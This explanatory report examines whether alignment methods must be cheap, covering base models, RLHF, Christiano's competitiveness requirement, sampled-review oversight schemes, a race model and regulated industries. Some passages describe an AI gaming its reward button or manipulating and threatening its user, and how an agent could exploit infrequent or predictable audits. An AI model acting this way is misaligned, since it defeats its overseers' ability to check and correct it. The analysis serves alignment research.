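# Must safe AI be cheap? The competitiveness requirement in prosaic alignment and the measured cost of assistant training

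## Base models, assistants and the question of cost

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano and some other alignment researchers came to believe that a solution would also have to keep systems competitive, because developers would abandon a method that made their systems much weaker, more expensive or later to arrive than a rival's. In 2022, work on chat assistants began to produce measurements that bear on this view. To interpret them, readers need to know what a language model does before it is trained to be an assistant, and what that training involves.

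### What a base model does with an instruction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. To write text, the model takes an opening from the user, adds a likely next token, and repeats. A base model is a language model with only this training. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, was a base model that customers used through a paid online interface, the API.

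Next-token training does not distinguish instructions from other text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT family of assistants, attributed GPT-3's faults partly to this gap between predicting the next word and performing the task a user wants. OpenAI's example was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued it with four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a pattern as though the prompt were text on a random webpage.

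*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a base model may respond to one question with several more because its training data may contain lists of questions. Such a list is therefore quite a reasonable prediction. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a base model might continue with a request for a cake recipe.

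Base models sometimes answer questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists four things that untuned models do with a question: repeat it, add further questions, supply context around it, or answer it in a way people dislike, for instance incoherently. The same model produces much more useful text if the user puts a few example instructions and answers before the real instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a small contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions.

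Without such help, the gap is wide. Hewitt and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Another language model judged which of two responses was better, with a correction for length. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would indicate equal quality.

### How assistant training works

Assistant training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Given *k* such pairs, each an instruction $x_i$ with its response $y_i$, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimize

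$$-\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)}{k}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response when the instruction stands in front of it. This average falls as the example responses become more probable. This is still next-token prediction, and what differs is the text. Each example follows a fixed layout: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker for the end. After enough examples the model's most probable continuation of anything in the user's position is an answer. (The layout brings small troubles of its own. A user may want to ask what the marker is for, and then the marker turns up inside the question.)

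For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write example responses. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the labelers. The labelers had to write prompts because the project needed plain instructions to get started, and customers of the ordinary GPT-3 models rarely sent them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins where the demonstrations stop. Labelers now compare responses instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts Ouyang and colleagues collected a ranking of between four and nine outputs, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training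 minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference between two rewards therefore stands for the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other: a difference of zero means an even chance, and a difference of one means about 73%. The fit is rough. In a test that split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their data about 72% of the time, and those of the remaining labelers about 70%. Labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%, so much of the roughness lies in human judgment itself.

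The developer then trains the instruction-tuned model against the reward model. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm with the name PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Here a difficulty arises, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. Training that pushes the score up far enough can end in text that scores well and that no person would choose. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the model in training maximizes

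$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuned model from which this stage started and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the model as training changes it. While the two assign a response the same probability, the logarithm is zero. It grows when the new model often produces a response that the starting model would have produced seldom, and the constant β sets how much reward such drift has to earn. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the usual name, KL penalty. InstructGPT's training also mixed in some ordinary next-token prediction, to protect performance on academic tests. Developers can repeat the cycle, with fresh comparisons of the newest model's outputs and a new reward model.

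Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, a narrower target than "human values".

### Alignment and capability

This report follows Christiano, who proposed in April 2018 to call an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gave the example of a human assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but he is aligned with her because he was trying to get what she wanted. Knowing more would make him better at his job without making him more aligned. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system and even less clear what "what the operator wants" means. Other researchers use the word more broadly,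 to include the problem of helping people find out what their values are.

A system that is aligned in this sense can still be harmful. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported Leike's own warning that InstructGPT follows instructions so well that someone could very easily teach it to be more racist or sexist.

In the moon-landing example, GPT-3 had the opposite fault to the apple-buyer's. It had learned plenty about Apollo 11 from its training data but used none of it to do what the user wanted. OpenAI described assistant training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new.

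Hewitt and colleagues have since supplied more direct evidence. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions removed, so the training data didn't show which answer belonged to which instruction. The resulting model won about 43% of head-to-head comparisons with the fully instruction-tuned version. They then wrote an adjustment by hand, with no training, that increased the probability of stopping as the text got longer, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. This raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The unmodified base model could already match instructions to answers, in the sense that it gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in about 80% of cases, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned model.

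Developers had by then begun to include instruction data in the original training, which makes base models harder to distinguish from assistants. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2 was trained this way. They got similar results from OLMo-7B, a weaker model whose makers had not intentionally included instruction data, so the finding probably does not depend on that data.

All of this concerns what models write. Labelers see a response but not the motive behind it, and they may prefer it because it keeps to the task, gets the facts right or reads better. A preference score combines these reasons, so it mixes alignment with capability. This hardly matters for an explanation of the moon landing, because anyone can check whether the answer is good. It would matter more for a system whose work its evaluators could not check, because a high score might reflect little more than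 what looks good to them.

### Prosaic alignment

Christiano was interested in systems like these some years before InstructGPT. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, said he had a doctorate in learning theory and had gone on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. In a post of 19 November 2016, Christiano made the case for what he called prosaic AI alignment, the attempt to align AI built with known machine-learning methods and without new insight into how intelligence works. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the range of intellectual work that people do, and he put the chance that developers would build it this way at better than 10%. He based this estimate on the previous thirty years, in which learning algorithms with a great deal of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding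 of how to think.

The argument does not depend on a larger number than that. Christiano reasoned that if AGI came by the prosaic route, researchers would learn little from the last steps toward it that made alignment easier, so they had no good reason to wait and could start on existing methods. He also expected much of the work to carry over to other kinds of AGI, which would probably use many of the same techniques.

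Some researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed. They thought nobody could align such a system without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano answered that impossibility is hard to establish, because one has to rule out every solution anyone might find. He added that strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable, since developers would then know that they could protect themselves only by coordinating with one another.

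Christiano was concerned that no one knew how to use reinforcement learning to train a system to carry out human wishes, although it could train one to maximize a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as a firm's profit. He thought developers might respond by limiting their most powerful systems enough to keep control of them. But any developer could gain an advantage by limiting its systems less, and that advantage would grow as the systems became more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came out of this line of work. Christiano and several colleagues first used it in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. He also co-authored later papers that extended it to summaries of text, as well as the InstructGPT paper.

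Early writers feared that alignment would be costly and that competition would push it aside as a result. About five years later, a technique from alignment research had made a product that people preferred. Labelers chose the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI made the assistants the default on its API. OpenAI said in its announcement that alignment techniques are less likely to be used if they make models worse at tasks people care about. The assistants' success could mean that the fear was mistaken, because customers want aligned systems and will pay for them. It could also mean that the fear was sound and that RLHF is cheap enough to meet the requirement that the fear implies. Or perhaps it tests neither idea, since the fear was about systems far more capable than GPT-3. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty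 of technical alignment, allows for optimism about current language models but warns that many of the reasons for it have been weakening.

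## What the competitiveness requirement says

Under the competitiveness requirement, a method for aligning AI succeeds only if it produces a system nearly as capable and as cheap as the best one developers could build with the same resources if they ignored alignment. The system built without regard to alignment is called the unaligned baseline, and a method that meets the requirement is called competitive. Christiano developed the idea in blog posts, a talk and replies to critics in the years up to 2017. His standard for "nearly" varied, and some methods would meet one version but not another.

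### The benchmark and its aligned counterpart

An early version of the requirement appears in *Scalable AI control*, an undated post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano last edited the blog's index on 2 February 2016, so the post probably dates from around then or a little earlier. By "AI control" he meant roughly what he later called alignment. He wanted to shrink the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. Such a gap could open if developers remained better at training systems to maximize profit than at training them to carry out human wishes.

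Christiano noticed a weakness in this formulation. Human values may be harder to satisfy than other values, in which case a gap would remain however good the control method was. He therefore proposed comparing systems on instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as staying secure or acquiring resources. He thought this covered most of what mattered, because he expected most catastrophes to come from AI systems that failed to pursue such subgoals on people's behalf.

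About a year later, Christiano (2017) gave a simpler picture in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the post. He compared a "benchmark AI" with an "aligned analog". The benchmark is the unaligned baseline, the system that people would build from the available ingredients if nobody worried about alignment. Researchers have to use the same ingredients to build an aligned system that is nearly as efficient as the benchmark and stays so as the ingredients improve. One slide presents the task as unfinished code. The program imports a reinforcement-learning algorithm from a library of capabilities, and the researcher has to write a function that takes a human expert and returns an agent that is, hopefully, aligned. The researcher doesn't choose the algorithm, and the function should also work with better ones published later.

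The ingredients determine the benchmark, so each kind of AI poses its own alignment problem. Christiano told one critic that he was looking for a general recipe for turning the intermediate products of a research program (hardware, models, optimization algorithms) into a benign AI that could compete with whatever the program produced. The critic replied that separate recipes for programs A and B might not be enough, because somebody could combine the two programs into an unaligned system that neither recipe could match. Christiano planned to handle A, then B, then the combination, starting with the combinations developers seemed most likely to use. He expected some combinations to bring new problems. He also expected that no recipe existed for some research programs, and thought that if he could demonstrate this, he could persuade people to treat those programs with care.

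### How small the extra cost must be

In another undated post, Christiano aimed for a modest additive overhead, meaning one that would stay the same however hard the problem and however capable the AI. His standard in *Scalable AI control* was slightly looser. He would have been pleased with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems. He wanted to exclude techniques that relied on insights nobody had yet had, or on extra work that was large relative to all AI research.

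He gave the most exact criterion on 6 February 2017. An alignment strategy would count as a success if its additional costs were sublinear, so that the share of resources going to alignment research and to overhead while the system runs would fall towards zero as AI systems became more powerful. Let *C* be the cost of the unaligned baseline, which serves here as a rough measure of its power, and let *T(C)* be the extra cost of the aligned version. The criterion is then

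$$\frac{T(C)}{C} \to 0 \quad \text{as } C \text{ grows.}$$

Suppose the baseline costs 100 units today, and its successors cost 10,000 and then 1,000,000. A fixed extra cost of 10 units passes because it shrinks from 10% of the baseline to 0.1% and then 0.001%. An extra cost equal to the square root of the baseline rises from 10 units to 100 and then 1,000, but it also passes because its share falls from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%. A method that always adds 1% fails because its share never shrinks, even though it is the cheapest of the three at the start.

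Read strictly, the 2017 criterion excludes the 1% technique that Christiano had earlier called great, though it is hard to believe he would have turned it down. In the post on additive overhead, he had written that he did not think zero overhead was necessary. He suspected that society could coordinate well enough, and had enough other safeguards, that things would be OK if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive. He offered no calculation for either figure. A method that permanently added 50% to the cost of every system would therefore miss his research target by a wide margin but still fall within the range he thought society could probably tolerate.

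He nevertheless recommended that researchers aim for no overhead, because a hard target would stop them from overlooking problems. He suspected that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would turn out to be completely impractical. He compared this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, that researchers should think about how to build an AI that acts autonomously for human values, whether or not building one is a good idea, because working on the harder problem keeps them from fooling themselves. This is advice about what to work on, not a forecast of how much overhead developers will accept.

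The competitiveness requirement covers more than money and computation. Christiano also did not want aligned systems to need much more data, or extra engineering for each new field of use, and he did not want developers to have to give up any particular technique.

### Why a slightly uncompetitive method might not do

Christiano gave two reasons for the requirement in February 2017. One is that it is fairly easy to tell whether a proposal could be competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive proposal will be. For example, a proposal that requires developers to avoid some technique X is not competitive in general, because X might turn out to be useful, but nobody knows in advance how useful it will be. A rule against very large language models would have seemed a small sacrifice in 2016 and an enormous one a few years later. Researchers who accept "small" sacrifices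 will be relying on guesses of this kind, and Christiano thought that such guesses tend to be too optimistic.

His other reason is the competitive pressure he described in 2016. A developer cannot use an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who want unaligned AI. Governments could respond with rules that require spending on alignment or restrict the use of certain systems. Christiano thought such rules would be very troublesome within one country and worse between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry could be overtaken by a less careful one.

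*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, gives the example of two countries in an arms race over artificial general intelligence. Both governments understand the danger, but neither wants a weaker AI than the other has. With a competitive method, each can build a powerful assistant that stays under its operators' control, and the assistants help to broker a treaty. In a worse version, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government, which is a bad outcome but still leaves humans in charge.

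According to Christiano's slides, if researchers fail to find an efficient aligned analog, society faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close they got. An extra cost of 5% would require only a weak agreement among developers, while a tenfold cost would require a very strong one. This argument about coordination applies only where skimping on alignment gives the developer something it wants, because developers don't need an agreement to avoid a system that is of no use to them.

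### Security and scalability

Christiano said he was most interested in algorithms that were secure, competitive and scalable all at once. Each property is easy to achieve without the others. He noted that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Similarly, a developer who leaves out alignment avoids any loss of competitiveness from it.

A secure method works even under the worst conditions an adversary could choose, and Christiano wanted researchers to show this through argument and analysis as well as experiments. He hoped AI systems would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, though he did not expect them to perform well in the worst case. The security requirement matters when measuring cost, because a method that only seems to work may be cheap because it leaves out the expensive part of the job.

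A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. Without scalability, a method could be competitive for a year or two and then fall behind. *Scalable AI control* gives the example of a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights ahead, and a system that copies people will copy the delay, however good its learning becomes. A rival system that learns from the goals of driving (avoid crashes, keep the ride smooth, arrive quickly) is not limited by human reaction time. Copying may barely reduce performance while learning algorithms are weak, but the loss grows as they improve.

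The same post also describes the opposite failure, in which a system's abilities improve but its alignment doesn't keep up. A user trains a system by pressing a reward button whenever it completes a task. Once the system is much better at planning parties than the user, it will produce plans that look good to the user but may not make for a good party. It also has reason to manipulate or threaten the user for more reward. To keep using the button, developers would have to keep adding fixes, and if each generation of systems needed more work than the last, the share of work spent on alignment might never fall.

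### How oversight could be cheap

Many readers doubted that an aligned system could be so efficient. Christiano answered with an argument about approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly. He used this design as a concrete example and did not mean to endorse it in particular.

*Human in counterfactual loop* gives the example of a system that trades assets under the rule that it should buy whatever it expects to cost more tomorrow. The rule sometimes fails, for example because the asset is frozen or the purchase is unethical or illegal. Nobody can list every such exception beforehand, but an overseer who looks carefully at a particular purchase can often recognize one. Let *R* be a reward that a computer can easily calculate on every trial, such as the money earned, and let *A* be the score that the overseer gives after a careful review. The developer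 wants an agent that maximizes *A* while spending little more than it takes to calculate *R*.

Most of the saving comes from keeping review out of ordinary operation. The overseer supplies training data, and the trained agent then acts immediately, using what it has learned about how the overseer would judge, so a slow overseer doesn't slow the agent down. Christiano concluded that if researchers could build an aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as the overseer to train an efficient aligned system. Such an overseer needs ten times the resources for the same work. If reviewing a decision takes as much work as making one, reviewing every trial adds ten trials' worth of resources to each, but reviewing one trial in a hundred adds only 10% to the total.

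To train on approval while reviewing so few trials, the developer gives the agent *R* every time. On a randomly chosen fraction ε of trials, the overseer also works out *A*, and the agent receives an additional reward of (*A* − *R*)/ε. The expected reward for an action is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\left(R + \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}\right) = R + (A-R) = A.$$

On average, the agent receives the same reward as if the overseer had reviewed everything. Suppose a purchase earns *R* = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the overseer finds it legally doubtful and would score it *A* = 0.5, and ε = 0.01. In 99 trials out of 100, the agent receives 0.8. In the other, it receives 0.8 − 0.3/0.01 = −29.2. The average is 0.5.

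Reviews can be expensive under this scheme. Christiano imagined an overseer who spends several hours reviewing a decision the agent made in a minute, and who asks hundreds of questions of AI assistants as powerful as the agent. If one review costs as much as 100 trials, reviewing every trial would multiply the cost per trial by 101. Reviewing 1% of trials (ε = 0.01) brings the average cost to 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 times the cost without review, which is the upper end of what Christiano thought tolerable.

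The developer pays for the saving in noise. For a given action the variance of the reward is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,(A-R)^2,$$

which at ε = 0.01 comes to 99 times the squared difference between approval and the cheap reward. The table shows how cost and noise trade off when a review costs 100 trials.

| Share of trials reviewed (ε) | Average cost per trial, where 1 is the cost without review | Standard deviation of the reward, as a multiple of the difference between *A* and *R* |
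|---|---|---|
| 100% | 101 | 0 |
| 10% | 11 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 31.6 |

In the example of the doubtful purchase, the difference is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 3. The agent would have to try that purchase roughly 890 times to bring the standard error of its average reward down to 0.1. If *R* had been off by only 0.02, four tries would have been enough. The true overhead can therefore be much more than double where *R* is a bad guide, because the agent needs more trials and each one is more expensive. Christiano's condition was that ε can be quite small if *R* is a good proxy for approval, but oversight matters most where *R* is a bad proxy.

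Christiano's remedy was to train a second model to predict the overseer's score from all the available information, including *R*. The agent receives the prediction *A′* on every trial and the correction (*A* − *A′*)/ε on the reviewed ones. The noise then depends on the predictor's errors, and he suggested setting ε to about their typical size. If both are 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.1, small enough to learn from. The developer could also choose the most informative trials for review instead of relying on chance alone.

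Even so, a fixed ε gives a fixed percentage of overhead, which fails the sublinear criterion. To meet it, the share of reviewed trials has to fall as systems improve. Christiano thought it could, because the difficulty of learning what people approve of does not depend on the difficulty of the task. If 10,000 reviews are enough to learn people's preferences, and each takes the resources of 100 trials, the reviews add the equivalent of a million trials. That doubles the resources needed for a training run of one million trials and adds 1% to a run of 100 million. But the number of reviews might not stay at 10,000. *Human in counterfactual loop* itself warns that the unforeseen possibilities get more extreme as the range of possible actions widens. A more capable agent has a wider range, so there may be more to learn about what people would approve of.

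### What the argument assumes

The calculation gives the right average only if the agent cannot tell which trials the overseer will review. It is also of little use for rare actions. If an agent does something harmful ten times during training and the overseer reviews 1% of trials at random, there is about a 90% chance that the overseer reviews none of the ten. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* relies partly on deterrence to handle such cases. The overseer audits at random and punishes subversion so harshly that the agent does not risk it, just as a huge penalty can deter a taxpayer who is 99% sure of getting away with fraud. The −29.2 in the trading example works the same way. But a penalty deters only an agent that expects it, and an agent that has never received one in training may not expect it. Christiano acknowledged that handling adversarial errors requires some minimum frequency of review.

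Someone also has to build an aligned overseer, though it can be inefficient. Under the FAQ's plan, overseers would question an agent about its reasons and check the answers thoroughly. To do this, they would need comprehensible descriptions of what the agent is thinking, and the FAQ lists getting these as a major open problem.

Above all, the overseer has to take account of everything relevant that the agent knows. Write *V(a)* for how good an action *a* really is by the user's values, and *A(a)* for the overseer's score. Christiano's condition is that for every action, and for any evidence *E* that the agent might have,

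$$\mathbb{E}[A(a)\mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a)\mid E].$$

When this condition holds, an agent that maximizes expected approval chooses the same actions as one that cares about the user's values directly. The overseer can make mistakes, as long as the agent cannot predict them. When the condition fails, the agent can predict that some action will score better than it deserves, and training pushes the agent towards that action. Christiano thought the condition realistic because the overseer has so much more time and help than the agent, and may be able to inspect the agent's internal state. He called the argument informal and said that no theory yet existed to make it precise.

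More time may not be enough to evaluate an agent's action, because it can learn complicated regularities from its training data and act well on them even when nobody, however patient, can work out why the action is good. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its overseers can approve the design and judge it by its results, but this carries the risks that oversight was supposed to remove. Or they can refuse because they don't understand it, but then they permanently give up a large range of things their AI could have done, which makes the system less competitive.

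One commenter doubted that overhead could be low. A cautious overseer might want an explanation of each proposed improvement and of why it is safe, in terms a person can follow. The AI would have to find those explanations and avoid every efficient action that might be an ethical disaster under values its overseer is unsure of. The commenter thought such an AI was unlikely to be only 1% less efficient than one whose overseer would try anything not obviously dangerous. Reviewing fewer trials would not reduce this loss of efficiency, because the agent applies the overseer's caution to everything it does after training.

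## A forecast or a rule for research

The statement that safe AI must be cheap can express three separate claims. The first is a research rule that people should work only on alignment methods that could turn out to be cheap. The second is a forecast that developers will drop a costly method if nothing enforces its use. The third is a forecast of how much more an aligned system will cost than the unaligned baseline. A person can accept any of these and reject the others. A researcher might follow the rule as a precaution while expecting alignment to cost almost nothing. Somebody who expects an enormous cost may also expect governments to make every developer pay it.

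### What Christiano claimed

In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano guessed that doing nothing special about control would work for the AI people would actually build. He expected developers to be good at making systems do what people want by the time they could build systems that do much at all. He studied worse scenarios anyway, stressing that they were a way to find research problems and not predictions.

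He compared this to working on safety features for a car company's 2018 model. An engineer who assumed the car would include all reasonable precautions would get nowhere, because somebody has to think of those precautions first, which means imagining a car without them.

Christiano's working assumptions were that reinforcement learning would remain the dominant method in AI, which he called plausible though unlikely, and that nobody would get better at designing rewards, which he called implausible. These would make little sense as predictions, but together they isolate the problem of what goes wrong if systems become much better at maximizing a reward while people become no better at choosing one.

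Even the rule in this post was milder than "work only on". Christiano called scalable control an especially good goal and described several others, including MIRI's approach of working backwards from a long-term vision, and toy problems in which control is already difficult. He was stricter by February 2017, when he thought most research programs were very unlikely to produce secure, competitive and scalable methods, and used those requirements to narrow his list of promising directions.

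Christiano also forecast in his slides that if researchers cannot produce efficient aligned versions of the systems that work, there will be an incentive to "skimp" on alignment and unaligned AI will grow in influence. A few weeks later he added that society would ultimately be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency. In a later interview he said he was very uncertain how much particular developers would care about the danger, or how far out of their way they would go to avoid it. His forecast is about what happens by default, and he left open how often people would do better.

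Christiano did not forecast the cost of alignment in these texts, unless the guess that doing nothing would work counts as a forecast of almost no cost. He did say in the interview that nobody yet knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial, and that developers would face a trade-off until someone did. Since he didn't predict that alignment would be expensive, the low cost of assistant training doesn't show that he was wrong.

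### The premises of the conditional forecast

The conditional forecast depends on four premises. The first is that a cheaper unaligned option exists and does the job the developer wants done. Leaving GPT-3 without assistant training saved OpenAI some work, but the model often answered a request with more requests, so OpenAI had little reason to prefer it. The premise is more plausible for a system that earns more money or wins more contracts because its developer skipped a slow review.

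Buyers must also notice performance more readily than safety. They will notice a faulty answer to a simple question within seconds, but may never notice that a system would behave badly in a rare situation, or that its work is subtly wrong in ways they can't check. They therefore have no reason to pay more for a system without those faults.

Next, no rule binds everyone, which was Christiano's worry about laws that stop at a border.

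Finally, a few defectors must be able to overtake the rest. Careful developers can tolerate carelessness in others if they are far ahead or if cutting corners gains only a little. Christiano doubted that they would have such a lead, because he expected the first very capable AI to arrive in a world already full of AI that was almost as good. In the interview he also said that a faster country gains without any war, since much of what there is to own, above all in space, is still unclaimed. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, he said, people could opt out and take things slowly.

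Christiano thought that even without competition, many people would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, just to have nicer things next year. He guessed that the problem might then be a third as large. So developers might sometimes drop a costly method even when one of the four premises fails.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned similar premises into a game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1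 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on differences in capability and the less it depends on willingness to take risks.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organizations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

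$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. A team that drops to *s* = 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 will win 59.5% of the time and succeed in nine-tenths of those wins, for a 54% chance overall. So it cuts its precautions, and its rival then has reason to do the same. They settle at *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's chance of success is 25%, half what it was when both chose total safety.

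The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and some variants, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Information about rivals' progress makes things worse because the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is. It can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows without being overtaken, which is almost none when a rival is just behind.

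The model also shows the effect of an alignment method that sacrifices less capability. Suppose total safety reduces a team's capability by *k* units instead of 1. Dividing every score by *k* gives the original game again, with μ/*k* in place of μ, so halving the loss of capability is equivalent to doubling μ. This lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for two teams at full enmity that know nobody's capability, but only from 80% to 60% for five such teams. In this model safety can reduce capability, but the loss has to be small relative to the differences in skill between teams, and smaller still when there are many teams. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggested that researchers favor technologies in which taking risks brings little benefit.

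The game contains no customers, regulators or courts. The first team to finish wins everything, and all the teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. Teams would presumably take more shortcuts if they thought the danger was imaginary, and fewer if they expected to lose their licenses. Armstrong and colleagues noted that friendly teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, but they did not model such agreements. Because the result is deduced from assumptions, evidence that developers behave this way has to come from elsewhere.

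### Industries that pay for safety

The conditional forecast that competition drives out costly safety measures applies only where nothing enforces them. Aircraft manufacturers, drug companies and nuclear operators have borne high safety costs for decades, even though they face competition and could save money by doing less. They do not refute the forecast, because governments enforce safety measures in all three industries.

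The history of drug regulation lets us compare the two conditions. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety, and it didn't, though a simple animal test would have revealed the danger. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Drug companies have since paid for years of trials, because a rival that skips them can't legally sell its drug. The case is evidence that rules matter, but it doesn't show that high costs are the problem, since the missing test would have been cheap.

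An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified it. Passengers can't inspect the flight controls, but crashes are public, investigators look for the causes, and manufacturers lose orders and pay damages. Competition still has an effect. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model and promoted it as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without extra simulator training. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators had certified the model after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. After the crashes, regulators around the world grounded it, which is a stronger response than the conditional forecast implies for an unregulated market.

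Nuclear power comes closest to the catastrophic risks that Christiano had in mind, but liability does less to keep it safe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, however much damage it does. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957, and relies heavily on licensing and inspection. Rules also differ between countries, and the Soviet reactors at Chernobyl lacked the full containment buildings that were usual in the West. Where safety rules are strict, utilities can avoid the expense by burning coal or gas, so a high safety cost may lead to fewer reactors instead of more dangerous ones. How much of nuclear power's expense is due to safety rules remains disputed.

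These industries suggest that developers will bear heavy costs for a long time when a regulator can keep carelessly made products off the market. Most of the rules followed accidents that killed many people but left governments able to legislate. A regulator must also be able to recognize a safe product. Regulators learned much of what they know about aircraft and drugs from crash investigations and clinical trials, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than the people who oversee them. A government can refuse to let foreign aircraft land, but it has less control over a rival state that uses an unsafe AI for its own purposes.

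### Forecasts of the cost

The most precise forecast that safety will be a large burden is in Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), a page on Arbital, a website for explanations and debate. He compared a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with a careless one that cuts every possible corner. Both have the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing power. Yudkowsky claimed that the responsible project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten.

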